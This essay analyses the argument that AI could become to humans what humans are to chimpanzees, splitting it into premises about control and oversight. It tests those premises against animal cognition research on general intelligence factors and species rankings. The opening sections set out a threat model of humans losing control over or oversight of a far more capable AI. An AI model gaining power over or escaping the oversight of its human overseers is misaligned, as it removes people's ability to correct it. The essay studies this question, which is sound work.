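# What Animal Cognition Shows About Large Differences in Ability Between Agents, and About Overseeing More Capable AI

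## The argument from animals to AI, and the terms it uses

According to the species argument, artificial intelligence (AI) may become to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, and humans could then neither control nor oversee it. The evidence for the argument comes from zoology. Humans and the other great apes have common ancestors and similar bodies, yet humans decide how much forest the other apes keep, and those apes have no comparable control over humans. Proponents attribute this to a difference in intelligence, and they expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to gain similar power over humans. Whether the comparison holds depends largely on findings from comparative cognition, the science of how different species learn, remember and solve problems.

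Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, uses the comparison in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Chollet, a software engineer, had complained that some people treat intelligence as a kind of superpower. Yudkowsky replied that this was a good description of a human "from the perspective of a chimpanzee". In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and that humanity's fate would come to depend in the same way on a machine superintelligence. The computer scientist Stuart Russell called this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019). In a passage quoted by the AI researcher Scott Emmons, Russell describes the problem as "whether humans can maintain their supremacy and autonomy"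 among machines much more intelligent than they are.

### Four premises and a conclusion

These are short, vivid statements, and several separate claims lie folded up in them. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Species can be ranked by general cognitive ability on one scale.
2. The difference between humans and chimpanzees is a distance on that scale, and a similar distance could separate AI from humans.
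3. An agent far above another in cognitive ability gains control over it.
4. An agent far below another in cognitive ability cannot understand, predict or check it.

The conclusion is that AI may become to humans what humans are to chimpanzees, and that humans could then neither control nor oversee it.

Premises 1 and 2 appear together in a diagram that Yudkowsky used in lectures and described in his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences. The diagram is a horizontal line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein, in that order, near the left end. The line continues far to the right, leaving room for other minds, including a future AI. Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein almost at the same point because, he argues, they have the same brain parts with perhaps a few minor adjustments, whereas a chimpanzee's brain has a different design.

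Premise 2 is a stronger claim than premise 1 because it goes beyond ranking to compare distances. Measuring distances requires a unit, and the choice of unit can change which distance is larger. Scott Alexander faced this problem in Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) when he tried the encephalization quotient (EQ), an animal's brain mass divided by the brain mass expected for its body mass. His figures are 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger by division (fivefold against threefold), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger by subtraction (5 points against 2). Alexander did not know which method to prefer. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* compares the same kind of distances without a formal unit.

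The usual evidence for premise 3 is that humans, who are "a bit like chimps but substantially smarter" in the words of the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, control the future of life on Earth, including that of chimpanzees. Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that intelligence gives humans power over other species, and that humans will build systems with superhuman intelligence and so face the problem of keeping power forever over entities far more powerful than themselves. Yudkowsky's reply to Chollet makes a slightly weaker claim, linking big gaps in cognitive ability to big gaps in the ability to shape the environment, which is not yet control over another agent. He went further in TIME in 2023, comparing humanity facing a hostile superhuman AI to "Australopithecus trying to fight Homo sapiens" (Australopithecus was a small-brained early relative of humans).

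Yudkowsky illustrates premise 4 in the same reply to Chollet. He imagines showing somebody in 1517 the design of an air conditioner that works by compressing a gas. That person does not know how pressure and temperature are related, so they could not recognise the design as a good way of cooling a house before seeing it work. He writes that the gap between a human and a chimpanzee is similar but much larger. The qualification "before seeing it work" matters, because the person could feel the cold air once the machine was running, even though they could not check the plan. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, rejects the parallel on other grounds, since humans already have physics, game theory and evolutionary theory to apply to any future mind, while chimpanzees have nothing similar to apply to humans.

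### Which premises each half of the conclusion needs

The conclusion combines two claims, one about oversight and one about control. Oversight means judging whether an agent's conduct and results are acceptable. Control is the power to stop or change what the agent does. They often go together, but it is possible to have one without the other. A newspaper reader who spots fraud in a bank's accounts has oversight of the bank but no control over it. A train passenger who can pull the emergency brake but can't see the track has some control and no oversight.

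The claim that humans could not control AI rests on premises 1, 2 and 3. Premises 1 and 2 allow for an AI far more capable than humans, and premise 3 implies that such an AI would have control. The claim does not depend on premise 4, because a prisoner may understand and predict the guard perfectly well and still be locked in.

This reasoning has a small gap. Under premise 3, the AI has control over humans, but the conclusion is that humans lack control over the AI. That follows only if the two cannot control each other. Russell's definition of power fills the gap when their objectives conflict. He defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives "regardless of the objectives and actions of others", and two agents with conflicting objectives cannot both have that ability. If their objectives agree, the step no longer follows, which helps explain why Russell's own remedy concerns the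 objectives of machines. He wants systems that are uncertain what humans want and therefore defer to them.

The claim that humans could not oversee AI depends on premises 1, 2 and 4, but not on premise 3. A patient can refuse an operation without being able to judge the surgeon's plan for it, so either half of the conclusion, about control or about oversight, could be true without the other. Evidence that clever animals fail to dominate less clever ones would count against premise 3 but would not reduce the worry about oversight. In practice, though, losing oversight weakens control, because a person who cannot tell good conduct from bad does not know when to intervene.

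As the argument stands, both halves depend on premise 1, because "far above" and "far below" need a meaning and a single scale supplies the simplest one, though another may be possible. Russell calls a one-dimensional scale of intelligence an oversimplification for AI. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, a magazine article adapted from his book, he points out that a machine could exceed humans in all relevant dimensions at once. One agent can be better than another at every skill that matters to a task without there being a single scale of intelligence. It would therefore be wrong to attribute all four premises to all three writers.

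### Cognition, intelligence and skill

In AI research, an agent is anything that perceives and acts. Russell's examples include humans, robots, corporations and thermostats. Cognition is how an animal takes in, stores, processes and acts on information. Leadbeater and Thornton (2025), in *Selection shapes diverse animal minds*, use the term broadly enough to include sensory processing and the learning of simple associations.

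Intelligence is harder to define. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter collected at least 71 definitions and condensed them into one, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Gogola, Joyce and colleagues (2025), in *NSF Workshop Report*, adopt this as a working definition after a meeting of neuroscientists who study animals from flies to humans, though they note that the field has no agreed definition. It is useful because it doesn't refer to language or brains, so it can apply to a crow, a person or a computer program. Yudkowsky reasons similarly when he argues that humans solve a more general problem than octopuses do, because humans can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot.

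However, the definition does not specify which environments to count or how heavily to weigh each. Suppose one animal does better in forests and another in deserts. Which animal ranks higher then depends on how heavily we weigh forests against deserts. The ranking is the same under any choice of weights only if one animal does at least as well as the other in every environment and better in at least one.

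Such mixed results are likely wherever animals have domain-specific skills, which are abilities that serve one kind of problem and can vary independently of others. Leadbeater and Thornton describe an example in *Heliconius* butterflies, which feed on pollen and must remember routes between plants that are far apart. These butterflies have evolved much larger mushroom bodies, the parts of an insect's brain that deal with learning and memory. Their long-term visual memory is better than that of related butterflies, but they do no better on tests of learning about smells.

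A capability gap is a difference in what two agents can do across a stated set of tasks. The tasks must be stated because a different set may give a gap of a different size, or one that favors the other agent. For example, *Heliconius* and its relatives differ in visual memory, but the tests found no gap in learning about smells. A capability gap need not be a distance on a single scale, so people can agree that humans and chimpanzees differ enormously in what they can do without accepting premise 2.

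### How researchers test an animal

Researchers can't ask a chimpanzee what it remembers, so they infer its abilities from its choices. In a simple test of memory for hidden food, for example, a chimpanzee watches a researcher put a grape under one of three identical opaque cups. Half a minute later, the researcher slides the cups within reach, and the chimpanzee gets whatever is under the first cup it touches. The researcher does this twelve times, choosing at random which cup hides the grape each time.

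An animal that remembers nothing and simply guesses will be right about one time in three, or about four times in twelve. It will get seven or more right in about 6.6% of such tests, and eight or more in about 1.9%. A common convention is to count a result only if luck would produce it less than 5% of the time, so the chimpanzee has to find the grape at least eight times.

Eight correct choices do not yet show memory. The chimpanzee may have smelled the grape, or the researcher may have glanced at the right cup. This is what a control condition is for: the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest as it was. Here the obvious change is to hide the grape behind a screen, so that the animal never sees where it goes. If the chimpanzee still finds it eight times out of twelve, something other than memory of the hiding is guiding the choice. If the score drops to around four, memory becomes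 the best explanation. (Against glances, a second person who does not know where the grape is can present the cups.)

Even then, passing the test is evidence that the animal has kept the information, but little evidence of how. Leadbeater and Thornton report a similar argument about sequences of actions. A chimpanzee hammering a nut or a gull opening a crisp bag seems to be following a plan, but a chain of learned associations, in which each step has become rewarding in itself, could produce the same behaviour.

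A failed test is even harder to interpret. Suppose that the chimpanzee remembers the right cup on a quarter of the trials and guesses on the others. It will then be right half the time, well above the one in three expected from guessing alone. But it will get the eight out of twelve needed to pass in only about one test in five. It will fail the other four, and a careless reader will conclude that it cannot remember the hiding place.

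More trials would fix that, but they would not help with an animal that is frightened of the cups or has just eaten. Leadbeater and Thornton mention hunger as a possible cause of apparent differences in ability between individuals. Researchers use the term contextual variables for features of a test, such as materials, senses, motivation and experience, that change scores without a change in ability. Several of these affect tests of ferrets. Gogola and colleagues note that ferrets do not use their paws for complex handling of objects, so a ferret may fail a puzzle that calls for dexterity even if it understands the puzzle. In vision experiments, ferrets do badly in early sessions because they must first discover that the picture in front of them is relevant to the task. Scientists have assumed that ferrets would struggle to recognise themselves in a mirror or grasp what other ferrets intend,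 but have not rigorously tested either ability.

Failure can still be useful evidence. If the same chimpanzee reliably takes the grape from under a transparent cup and fails only with opaque ones, then it wants the grape, can reach it and is not afraid of cups, so a gap in memory or understanding becomes a much more plausible explanation. Comparisons between species need even more care, because a cup that is easy to lift with a hand may be hard to lift with a beak.

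### The ladder

Long before anyone ran such tests, people ranked animals on a ladder with humans at the top. Leadbeater and Thornton write that modern evolutionary biology rejects a linear scale with primates at its head, and regards every living species as the end point of its own line of descent. They still find remnants of the ladder in the study of animal minds. Darwin discussed minds in terms of how closely they resembled the human mind, and held that the difference between humans and the higher animals was "one of degree and not of kind". Comparative cognition also grew out of psychology, which mainly studies people.

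In the biologists' view, a chimpanzee is not an unfinished human, because its ancestors have been evolving for as long as ours have since the two lines split. But premise 1 does not strictly require the evolutionary ladder. Species can be ranked by body mass without assuming that evolution aims at greater mass, and it might be possible to rank them by general cognitive ability in the same way. That ability would first have to be a single quantity, and researchers dispute whether one general factor underlies the abilities of animals even within a single species.

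## Is there a general factor of ability within a species?

People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well at arithmetic and at puzzles with shapes, even though these tests seem to require different skills. Psychologists call this pattern, in which scores on every pair of tests are positively correlated, the positive manifold. They summarise the correlations with a statistical factor, g. Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, count the positive manifold among the most replicated findings about differences between people. They write that in humans g typically accounts for around 40% of the variance in test scores, and that it predicts school achievement, job performance and health better than narrower abilities do.

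Individual chimpanzees, magpies and mice also differ in ability from others of their species. If the ones that remember well also reason well and learn fast, ability within those species behaves somewhat like a single quantity, and premise 1 becomes easier to believe. If memory does not predict reasoning or learning, it is hard to see what a general ranking of species would measure.

### From a table of scores to g

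The entries in the table are correlations. A correlation of 1 means that an animal's score on one task exactly predicts its score on the other, and a correlation of 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other. The square of the correlation is the share of the variance in scores on one task that scores on the other predict. Variance is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average. For a correlation of 0.18, that share is about 3%.

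Suppose researchers give five tasks to a very large group of chimpanzees, and every pair of tasks correlates at 0.18. They rescale the scores so that each task has a variance of 1, which makes the total variance 5. Then they find the weighted sum of the five scores that varies most from one chimpanzee to the next. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise scaling up the weights would increase the variance without limit. This weighted sum is the first principal component, and animal researchers commonly treat it as g.

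All five tasks are alike in this example, so the best weights are equal. The variance of the weighted sum is then one fifth of the total of all 25 entries in the table. Five of those entries are 1 (each task correlates perfectly with itself) and twenty are 0.18:

(5 + 20 × 0.18) / 5 = 1 + 4 × 0.18 = 1.72

The first component accounts for 1.72 of the total variance of 5, or 34.4%. Each task's loading, which is its correlation with the component, is the square root of 0.344, or about 0.59.

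A common rule is that g exists when every task loads positively on the first component and that component explains more than 30% of the variance. *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023) uses this rule, for example. The imaginary chimpanzees meet it, even though no task predicts more than 3% of the variance in any other. Their first component explains 34%, much more than 3%, because each task also contributes its own variance to the component. The first component would explain 20% even if the five tasks had nothing in common.

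That starting level depends on the number of tasks. With k tasks and an average correlation of r, equal weights give a share of (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k. A correlation of 0.18 yields 45% with three tasks, 34% with five and 26% with ten. Even three unrelated tasks give 33%, which is above the 30% mark. A battery of ten tests would need an average correlation of about 0.33 to reach the human figure of 40%.

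These figures assume a sample so large that chance has no effect, and few laboratories have that many animals. In a sample of twenty, two unrelated tasks will show a correlation stronger than 0.2, positive or negative, about four times in ten. Five tasks make ten pairs, and the first component is the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance, so any chance correlations among those pairs make it larger. With twenty animals and five unrelated tasks, it will account for about a third of the variance on average, so a first component of 34% is what we should expect even if the abilities are unrelated.

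The other half of the rule, that all the tasks load in the same direction, is harder to meet by chance. Unrelated tasks are as likely to load negatively as positively, so three of them will all load in the same direction one time in four, and five will do so only about one time in sixteen. A better test is to shuffle each task's scores among the animals, which destroys any real connection between tasks, and then extract the first component again. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often chance alone matches the real result.

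### Monkeys, birds and mice

The value of 0.18 in the example is realistic. Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between cognitive tasks in animals and found an average of 0.185, which they regard as relatively weak support for general intelligence. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.087 to 0.287, so the average is very probably above zero. With a battery of five tasks, the lower end would give a first component of 27%, which fails the 30% rule, and the upper end would give 43%, which is above the usual human figure.

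In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) gave one of the broadest test batteries to 22 captive cotton-top tamarins, which are small monkeys. The 11 tasks included reaching around a transparent barrier, telling numbers apart, tracking hidden objects and grabbing at a swinging raisin. All the tasks loaded on a general factor, with loadings from 0.25 for the raisin task to 0.54 for a task with two barriers. In that task, the monkey found food behind barrier A five times, then watched it go behind barrier B and had to resist returning to A. The general factor accounts for about 13% of the variance in scores (the average squared loading). A first principal component would account for more, because factor analysis leaves out the variance unique to each task. The loadings imply an average correlation between tasks of about 0.12.

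Loadings in this model are square roots of shares of variance, so they cannot be negative. A better test is how well each monkey's estimated general ability predicted its results. When two monkeys were compared on a task, the one with the higher estimate did better 64.5% of the time, and only 2.4% of 10,000 sets of random scores predicted results as well. Three of the four tasks with the lowest loadings were also the ones that least clearly measured thinking, which helps the case for g. One of them, for example, measured how long a monkey spent exploring a box, which has no correct answer.

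Field researchers have given similar test batteries to wild birds. In *Wild psychometrics*, twenty New Zealand robins attempted six tasks, and scores on most of them correlated only weakly and not significantly. The first component still explained over 34% of the variance, and the researchers concluded that the robins have a factor like human g. That percentage is unimpressive in so small a sample, but all six tasks loaded positively, which would happen by chance about one time in 32, and the result held up in a shuffling test.

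Larger percentages often come from studies with fewer tasks. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* reports a first component that explained 59.5% of the variance in 38 pied babblers, but it used only three tasks, and only one of the three correlations was significant (0.65, between learning which option held food and learning that the food had switched). The highest figure comes from *Waiting for a better possibility*, where one component explained 93.4% of the variance in five tasks given to corvids, the family that includes crows and jays. For one component to explain that much, the tasks would have to correlate at about 0.92 on average. On many animal tests, scores on the same test do not correlate that strongly from one day to the next, so the result is more likely to be peculiar to this sample than true of corvids in general.

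Results from laboratory mice are more consistent. According to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, repeated experiments with a battery of five learning tasks found positive correlations between all the tasks and a first component that explained 38–43% of the variance. Critics reply that most tasks in mouse batteries involve navigation, so the common factor may be navigational skill. Blackburn, Ashton and colleagues (2024) raised this problem in *Investigating the relationship between physical cognitive tasks and a social cognitive task* and tried to avoid it in their study of wild Western Australian magpies. In an earlier study of the species, the first component explained 64.6% of the variance across four tasks, none of them social. Blackburn and colleagues used three physical tasks (learning which colour marked food, remembering a location and choosing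 the larger amount) and one social task, in which the bird watched a person hide cheese in one of eight wells and then searched for it.

The correlations in this battery ranged from −0.06 to 0.18, and none was significant. Among the 36 birds that finished all four tasks, the first component explained 41% of the variance. The physical tasks loaded on it at 0.63 to 0.79, but the social task at only 0.29. The average loading was 0.61, just above 0.58, the top of the range that shuffled scores produced 95% of the time. The social task dominated a second component with a size of 1.02, which Blackburn and colleagues take as tentative support for separate physical and social domains. But any single task contributes a size of 1 on its own, so the second component may just be one task that did not fit with the others. Blackburn and colleagues also say that one social task cannot settle the matter.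 The memory score is a further problem because it added up three days of searching, and the birds did no better than chance on the first two.

These batteries are easier to compare after adjusting for the number of tasks. The first component always explains at least as much variance as a component that weights every task equally, so solving the formula for the average correlation gives an upper limit on it.

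| Animals | Source | Tasks | First component | If tasks were unrelated (no noise) | Ceiling on average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pied babblers | *General cognitive performance declines with female age* | 3 | 59.5% | 33% | 0.39 |
| Magpies, one social task | Blackburn and colleagues | 4 | 41% | 25% | 0.22 |
| Laboratory mice | *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* | 5 | 38–43% | 20% | 0.23–0.29 |
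| Robins | *Wild psychometrics* | 6 | 34% | 17% | 0.21 |

The true average correlation can be far below the ceiling. In *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, a study of pheasants, the first component of four traits explained 35% of the variance, similar to the figure for the robins. But one of the traits tended to correlate negatively with the others, and the average of all six correlations was about 0.03.

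The choice of tasks can also determine whether g appears. van Horik, Langley and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks*, raised pheasant chicks under identical conditions and gave them nine tasks. For the 31 birds that completed all nine, the main factor was no larger than shuffled data would give. The researchers then analysed all 84 possible sets of six tasks. Fourteen sets produced a significant factor, explaining roughly 29–36% of the variance. A team that had used only one of those fourteen sets could have reported g in pheasants in good faith.

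g did not appear in the largest of these field samples, in which Rochais and colleagues tested 143 wild striped mice in South Africa on attention, problem-solving, learning and self-control. The first component explained 20.4% of the variance, close to what unrelated scores would give, and the self-control task did not load positively on it. The researchers also recorded which mice survived the dry season. Mice that quickly mastered pushing open a door to get home lived longer, but mice that were good at pulling lids off food wells died sooner. The first component did not predict survival, and any overall score would have combined two kinds of problem-solving that were related to survival in opposite directions.

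### Better measurements, and what they found in apes

Unreliable tests can make the correlation between two abilities look weaker than it is. A test's reliability is the share of the variance in its scores that reflects real differences between individuals rather than error. The correlation between scores on two tests equals the true correlation between the abilities multiplied by the square root of the product of the tests' reliabilities. If two abilities correlate at 0.36 and each test has a reliability of 0.5, the scores will correlate at 0.18.

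This problem was severe in the pheasant study. Two of the tasks were the same colour-learning task with different colours, green and blue in one and yellow and pink in the other. Scores on the two versions correlated at −0.07, and at 0.13 when the rewarded colour switched. A score that barely predicts performance on the same task in new colours can hardly predict performance on different tasks, so the absence of a general factor in this battery is weak evidence that pheasants have none.

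Bohn, Eckert and colleagues (2023), in *Great ape cognition is structured by stable cognitive abilities*, dealt with this by testing the same 43 apes every two weeks for a year and a half at the Wolfgang Köhler Primate Research Centre in Leipzig Zoo. The apes had to find food by the rattle of a shaken cup, or infer from a shaken cup's silence that the food was in the other one. They also chose between five pieces of food and seven, and between one pellet now and two after 20 seconds. In the one social task, a person handing over food stopped and looked at the ceiling, and the researchers noted whether the ape looked up too.

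Reliability was around 0.75 for every task except the choice between five and seven pieces, where it was about 0.5. More than 75% of the reliable variance came from lasting differences between individuals, rather than from temporary states such as hunger or distraction. In the first half of the study, only one pair of abilities correlated substantially. In the second half, when the food-delay task replaced one that had failed, that pair and four other pairs did. The ability to follow a person's gaze was mostly not correlated substantially with the other abilities. Poor measurement cannot easily explain this, because the gaze task was among the reliable ones.

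A larger set of tasks made the division clearer. Bohn, Völter and colleagues (2026), in *Individual Differences in Great Ape Cognition Across Time and Domains*, gave six tasks to 48 apes in ten sessions and added the same animals' results from other tests. The nonsocial tasks correlated positively and substantially with one another. The social tasks did not correlate with the nonsocial ones or with each other. An ape that was good at following a person's attention was no more likely than the others to be good at understanding a communicative cue. "We do not find these clusters that we expect to be there," Bohn told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Like Humans, Great Apes Think Differently From Each Other* (2026). He added that nobody has built tests specifically to assess the different parts of ape cognition.

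These results may not reflect a g within a species, because both samples mixed chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. In the 2023 sample, only 24 of the 43 apes were chimpanzees. The five orangutans did best on the nonsocial tasks and worse on the social one. If one species is good at all the nonsocial tasks, those tasks will correlate in the mixed group even if they are unrelated among chimpanzees alone. Bohn and colleagues think there were too few animals to reliably show species differences, but this also makes it hard to rule out such differences as part of the explanation for the correlations.

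In an earlier comparison, Herrmann and colleagues gave chimpanzees and young children the same standard set of physical and social tasks, the Primate Cognition Test Battery. In a 2010 reanalysis, which Blackburn and colleagues summarise, the children's scores fell into three groups: spatial, physical and social. The chimpanzees' scores fell into two, one for tracking where a reward was and one that combined quantities, causes and communication. In the Leipzig study, by contrast, the social tasks did not join any group. But neither study found in apes the separate social ability that appeared in children.

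Abilities can form several groups and still share a general factor, g. In the most widely accepted model of human ability, tests form groups such as memory or speed, and these groups correlate with each other. Bognár, Turcsán and colleagues (2024), in *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition*, argue that many earlier studies of dogs could not have detected such a hierarchy. Those studies stopped at the first level of factors and then rotated them, which means recalculating the loadings to make each factor easier to interpret. The usual form of rotation keeps the factors uncorrelated, which hides anything they share.

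Their own study tested 129 dogs on seven tasks, including following a pointing hand, getting food out of a box with a hidden opening and inventing new actions for a reward. They retested many of the dogs to check reliability and used a separate learning task to check what the factors meant. They describe canine cognition as hierarchical. However, the dogs were 2.6 to 14.5 years old, and attention, memory and learning all decline in old dogs. Ageing could therefore make scores on different tasks correlate across the group, even if they were only weakly correlated among dogs of the same age.

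### What positive correlations are evidence of

In everyday speech, general intelligence means something like the ability to reason and adapt to new situations, while g is a statistic calculated from test scores. Burkart and colleagues distinguish the two, then try to connect them in their case for general intelligence in animals. The connection is strong in humans. g correlates at an average of 0.72 with working memory, the ability to hold information in mind and use it, and it also correlates with brain size. Alternatively, an animal's mind could consist entirely of domain-specific skills. Their example is a digging wasp measuring a hole for its larva, which has to start over if it is interrupted at any step. They argue that rodents and primates cannot have only such skills, since tests of both have produced results consistent with g.

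Burkart and colleagues also argue that learned skills can become so automatic with practice that they look like instincts. They call these skills secondary modules. A person who has practised algebra for years solves easy equations quickly and without effort, though algebra is not innate. Similarly, chimpanzees from communities that use tools see a stick as a potential tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities do not. A fast, specialised skill is therefore poor evidence against general intelligence, because general learning may have produced it. Burkart and colleagues conclude that animal minds combine inherited and learned skills in proportions that vary between species. They add that g still needs validation as a measure of general intelligence, which rodent studies increasingly provide but primate and bird studies mostly do not.

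Critics replied in commentaries on the article. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, object that g is "a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait", and that a pattern in how individuals differ does not show how their minds work or evolved. Arden and Zietsch (2017) state their main point in their title, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. For example, among used cars of one model, those with good brakes tend to have good lights and a good battery, because some owners look after their cars better than others. A factor analysis would find a general factor of car quality, even though no single part does the job of the brakes, lights and battery.

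Banerjee and colleagues had already accepted much of this in their work on tamarins. They suggested that some general property of brain tissue could vary between individuals and raise or lower the performance of many specialised systems together. A mind made of separate modules would then still have a g. This answers the objection that modules rule out g, but it also means that finding g does not show that an animal has a general-purpose ability to reason.

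At least three other mechanisms can produce the table from the worked example, in which every pair of tasks correlates at 0.18. One is a common non-cognitive cause. Suppose that hunger accounts for 18% of the variance in each of five tasks with food rewards. Each task then correlates with hunger at 0.42, the square root of 0.18, and each pair of tasks correlates at 0.42 × 0.42, or 0.18. Bohn and colleagues mention lasting differences in attentiveness or motivation as a possible source of the correlations in their apes. Repeated testing can't remove these differences, because they persist from one test to the next. Blackburn and colleagues checked their magpies for signs of motivation, such as body mass and how quickly a bird approached the task, and found that none predicted performance.

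Overlap between tasks can do the same. If a brain has a thousand small, independent processes and each task draws on a random 180 of them, two tasks will share about 32 processes, and their scores will correlate at about 32/180, which is again 0.18. No process in this brain is general, since each one serves only some of the tasks.

In the mutualism model, which Burkart and colleagues attribute to van der Maas and colleagues (2006), abilities start out independent and strengthen one another as they develop. A young animal with a good memory keeps more of what it learns about objects, and knowing more about objects gives it more to remember. By adulthood its abilities correlate without having had a common source. Burkart and colleagues are willing to count this as a form of general intelligence, and they point out that species with large brains mature slowly and so have more time for these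 interactions. If the model is right, correlations should be weaker in young animals than in adults, so the pheasant chicks, which were four to eight weeks old, would be less likely than adults to show g.

Genetic data offer another way to look for a general factor. *Genomic data can illuminate the architecture and evolution of cognitive abilities*, also a commentary on Burkart and colleagues, argues that genetic correlations between distinct abilities would show a shared biological basis and rule out artefacts. This slightly overstates the case, because appetite is also partly inherited and could produce genetic correlations between any tasks rewarded with food. The method also requires many related animals. In *Heritability and correlations among learning and inhibitory control traits*, the estimated genetic correlation between self-control and learning about locations in pheasants was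 0.69, with a standard error of 0.53, so the true correlation could be close to zero or nearly perfect.

Even if these studies had all found a strong g with a known cause, we could not use it to measure how far apart a chimpanzee and a human are in ability. *Dopamine D1 receptor density in the mPFC responds to cognitive demands*, a study of laboratory mice, explains how researchers give an individual animal a score for general ability. They express its result on each task as a distance from the group's average, then combine those distances, giving more weight to tasks with higher loadings. The score is therefore relative to the other animals in the sample. If a chimpanzee and a child each score 1, both are well above the average of their own group, but we can't tell from these scores which of them can do more. To rank species, researchers have to analyse the average scores of whole species,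 and the factor they extract, G, is a different quantity from g.

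## Can species be ranked on one scale?

G comes from the same kind of table as g, except that each row holds a species' average scores instead of one animal's scores. This means either factor can exist without the other. Suppose three species average 80, 60 and 40 on a memory test and 40, 60 and 80 on a puzzle-box test. Within each species, healthy animals beat sickly ones on both tests, so each species has a g. But there is no G, because the species that remember best are the worst at opening boxes. Suppose instead that the species average 30, 50 and 70 on both tests, and that memory is unrelated to box-opening among animals of the same species. Then there is a perfect G but no g.

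Something like the second case may exist in real primates. In *A Modular Mind?*, Amici, Barney and colleagues (2012) analysed how 99 apes and monkeys from seven species performed on 17 tasks. Overall differences between species accounted for 17% of the variance, and lasting differences between individuals of the same species for less than 4%, though individual differences were hard to detect because each animal had between one and ten trials on most tasks. The mixed results on g in robins, magpies and apes therefore leave premise 1 open, and only comparisons between species can test it.

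### Order, distance and being better on every relevant skill

People who rank species may be making any of three claims. The first is that species can be put in order, which is all that premise 1 needs. The second is that we can measure how far apart they are, which premise 2 needs. A list of finishing places in a race gives the runners' order, but doesn't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute.

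We can still claim that one species is better than another at every relevant skill. This claim doesn't require a unit or a single scale, but it leaves many pairs of species unranked because each may be better at something.

Scores from the Primate Cognition Test Battery, which Herrmann and colleagues used to compare chimpanzees with children, illustrate all three. The battery has 16 tasks in six groups. Three groups cover the physical world (space, quantities and causality), and three cover social skills (social learning, communication and theory of mind, which means working out what others see, want or know). In most tasks the animal chooses between two or three cups or other objects and gets the food if it chooses correctly, so an animal that guesses will be right 50% or 33% of the time.

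The four space tasks use three cups. In spatial memory, the animal has to remember which two hold food. In object permanence, it tracks a small cup that leaves its reward under one of the larger ones. In rotation the whole tray turns, and in transposition the cups swap places. The noise and intentions tasks use only two cups. In the noise task, the researcher shakes both and one rattles. In the intentions task, the researcher tries and fails to get into one of the cups before the animal chooses. Gaze following involves no choice. The researcher looks up, and an observer notes whether the animal looks up too.

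Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave the tasks to 13 long-tailed macaques and 5 olive baboons. Fichtel, Dinter and Kappeler (2020), in *The lemur baseline*, gave them to three species of lemur, primates with relatively small brains whose line split from that of monkeys and apes about 60 million years ago. These are the average percentages of correct responses on seven tasks:

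| Task | Macaques | Baboons | Ring-tailed lemurs | Score without the skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial memory | 68 | 83 | 56 | 33 |
| Object permanence | 65 | 71 | 38 | 33 |
| Rotation | 46 | 49 | 41 | 33 |
| Transposition | 39 | 73 | 42 | 33 |
| Noise | 56 | 50 | 59 | 50 |
| Gaze following | 57 | 33 | 30 | 10 (monkeys), 20 (lemurs) |
| Intentions | 62 | 82 | 84 | 50 |

Whether baboons rank above macaques depends on how much weight each task gets. Baboons lead by 34 points on transposition and trail by 24 on gaze following. If only these two tasks count and transposition gets a share w of the weight, baboons rank first when 34w is greater than 24(1 − w), or when w is above 24/58 (about 41%). Baboons lead 53 to 48 with equal weights, but macaques lead 52 to 45 when transposition gets 30%.

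The threshold also depends on the units. We could measure each score as a fraction of the way from chance to a perfect score, which seems just as reasonable as using raw percentages. Baboons then come first once transposition carries 34% of the weight. At a weight of 38%, baboons would come first on the adjusted scores but not on the raw percentages.

Baboons beat macaques and ring-tailed lemurs on all four space tasks, so they rank first on space whatever positive weights we give the tasks. The order of the other two species depends on the weights, because lemurs did better than macaques on the transposition task, but lemurs rank higher only if transposition gets most of the weight. Baboons did worse than ring-tailed lemurs on the noise task, so if we add that task, baboons no longer rank first under every set of weights.

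These averages come from few animals, including only five baboons. Between the two monkey species, only the difference in transposition was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the baboons' gaze following runs from 8% to 60%, which includes the macaques' average, so the baboons' lower score may be due to chance. Chance is a problem for any claim that one species is better at every relevant skill, because the more tasks there are, the more likely it is that a species that really is better at all of them will score lower on one.

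Even when tests of one skill put species in a clear order, the distances between them can be unclear. *Where's the cookie?* compares monkeys' scores on five versions of the transposition task with earlier results from apes and dogs. On all five, the apes had a higher average than the monkeys, and the monkeys had a higher average than the dogs, so no weighting of the versions can change the order. But on one version the monkeys were 0.89 points ahead of the dogs and 0.26 behind the apes, so the gap between monkeys and dogs was 3.4 times the gap between monkeys and apes. On another version the gaps were 1.19 and 0.91, a ratio of only 1.3. On two versions every ape scored exactly 4, apparently the maximum, and a harder test might have put them further ahead. The data therefore don't settle how the monkeys' distance from the apes compares with their distance from the dogs.

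### Evidence for a single scale

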